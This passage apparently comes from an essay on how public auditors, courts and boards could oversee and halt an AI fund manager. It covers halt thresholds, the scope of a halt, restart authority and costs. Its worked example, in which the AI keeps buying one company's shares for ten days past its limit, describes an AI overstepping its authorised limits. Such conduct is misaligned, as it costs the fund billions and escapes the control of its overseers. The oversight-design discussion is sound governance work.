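(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8.7%

This is above 5.7%, so the auditor should halt the trading, even though more than nine in ten of these halts would be mistakes. Over a year of 250 trading days, the mistaken halts would cost about 750 million euros on average, while the justified ones would save about 1.2 billion. If the alarm went off on 2% of normal days instead, the chance of real harm when it sounded would be only about 4.5%, so the auditor should ignore the alarm unless there was other evidence.

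An auditor who had halted the fund needlessly several times in a row might hesitate the next time, even if each halt had been sensible. Politicians could also easily add up the cost of the false alarms. The fund and the auditor should therefore agree on the threshold, and on how to estimate *L* and *C*, before anything goes wrong. The auditor should check the fund's estimate of *C* with particular care. If the fund claimed that a needless halt would cost 2 billion euros, the threshold would rise from 5.7% to about 29%.

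A short pause is often a better first step. Pausing trading for ten minutes would avoid a loss of about 167 million euros if the harm were real. If a needless pause cost 5 million, pausing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of harm was above about 3%. The staff could also use the time to find out what was happening.

### What a halt should cover and who can end it

In most cases "stop" should mean that the AI fund manager can place no new orders and that the brokers cancel those still waiting. Selling everything is much more drastic. Tangen explains that the Norwegian fund is so large that its trades can move the price of a share. If selling the whole imagined portfolio cost just 1% in lower prices, the fund would lose 10 billion euros, twice what it was trying to save.

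A complete freeze is also dangerous. The fund might have bought American shares but not yet the contract that protects it against a fall in the dollar, and it may have to hand over collateral on its derivatives within days. The order should list the transactions that people can still carry out, such as payments that are due and unfinished hedges. If the run has left the fund with shares it never wanted, people can sell them gradually.

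A simple backup program could keep the fund close to its benchmark during the halt. The auditor would have to approve it in advance, like any other model. The fund would then miss fewer trades, so *C* would fall and the auditor could halt the AI fund manager on weaker evidence.

The board should decide when to restart the AI fund manager, after stating in writing what went wrong and what has changed. If the auditor had to approve the restart, the board could blame the auditor for the next failure. But a board under pressure to make money might restart too soon, so the auditor should be able to ask a judge to extend the halt.

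The auditor's own order should lapse quickly, for example at the end of the next trading day. A judge could extend it by ten trading days at a time. This division between auditor and judge resembles the English advisory notice. A Brazilian suspension can last about 60 working days, which may suit a tender but would block 600,000 of this fund's trading orders.

If an order lapses before anyone has found the fault, the backup program can keep running. The board can still switch the AI fund manager back on, but doing so against a written warning would make a later case against board members much easier to prove.

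### What each model does best

A report-only audit office is well suited to investigating AI failures because many of them have no obvious culprit. The office can replay the model's decisions, test the model on new cases and examine the contract with the supplier, without having to prove that anybody was negligent. Its findings can also help other funds that use the same model.

An audit office that can only report needs a legislature that wants to act, which may be a problem when the fund is making money. If an AI fund manager earned 12% a year by taking hidden risks, few legislators would want to replace it because of a critical report, and the government might already have spent part of the gains. The UK Parliament struggled to get changes even at NS&I, which was failing in public.

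A court of accounts can act even if the governing majority is content with the fund. Its orders are binding however popular the fund is, and the people accused have a right to answer the charges before an independent judge. The court can also settle questions that audit reports leave open, such as whether a board must replace a model after a serious warning. A ruling on that would guide every other public fund in the country.

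The court can impose sanctions only for a legal breach, and a badly designed model can lose large sums without one. The court is also slow. An AI fund manager might go through dozens of versions during a dispute as long as the Morgan Stanley case.

### A combined design

A government could combine the two models by matching each power to the kind of decision it suits:

- A report-only audit office has full access to the fund's logs and to a copy of the model for testing. It publishes its findings at least twice a year.
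- A separate approval unit checks mandates, model versions and very large positions, but only against written rules.
- Brokers enforce fixed limits automatically. A duty auditor can halt trading until the end of the next trading day, and only a judge can extend the halt.
- A court can fine people who ignore a binding order, hide records or switch off a control. As in South Africa, a warning comes first, except when someone has acted deliberately.

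Compensation would come mainly from the supplier's bond and insurance, not from these fines.

The extra checks would cost little. If the approval unit and the duty auditors employed 60 people at 150,000 euros each, they would cost 9 million euros a year. The Norwegian fund spends 0.023% of its value on internal management, which would be 230 million euros for a fund of 1 trillion euros. The checks would add about 4% to that amount.

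Keeping the approval unit separate from the auditors who write the reports would reduce the risk that auditors have to judge a model they once approved, but both would still belong to the same state. The fund's managers might also become less careful. For example, a risk officer who knows that an outside auditor has approved the model and is watching the trades may be slower to report a problem.

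A more serious objection is that the power to halt trading should belong to the fund's own staff, who know the model, see its orders immediately and can stop it in seconds. An outside auditor would need a live data feed and people who understand trading, and might still call a sensible strategy harmful because it looked unusual. On this view, the auditor should make sure that the fund has a working stop button, test it without warning, and otherwise not intervene.

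This objection is largely right for a run that lasts minutes or hours. The brokers' automatic limits and the fund's own staff would nearly always act first, and the duty auditor would be useful mainly if they failed. The unannounced tests would probably prevent more losses than the auditor's power to halt trading.

The objection is much weaker when the harm builds up over days. In the earlier example, the AI fund manager kept buying one company's shares for ten trading days after reaching its limit, and the fund's staff did not stop it. An auditor with only a nightly list of holdings would have seen the breach on the first evening. A halt the next morning would have left the fund 1 billion euros over its limit instead of 10 billion. When the price halved, the fund would then have lost 500 million euros on those extra shares instead of 5 billion.
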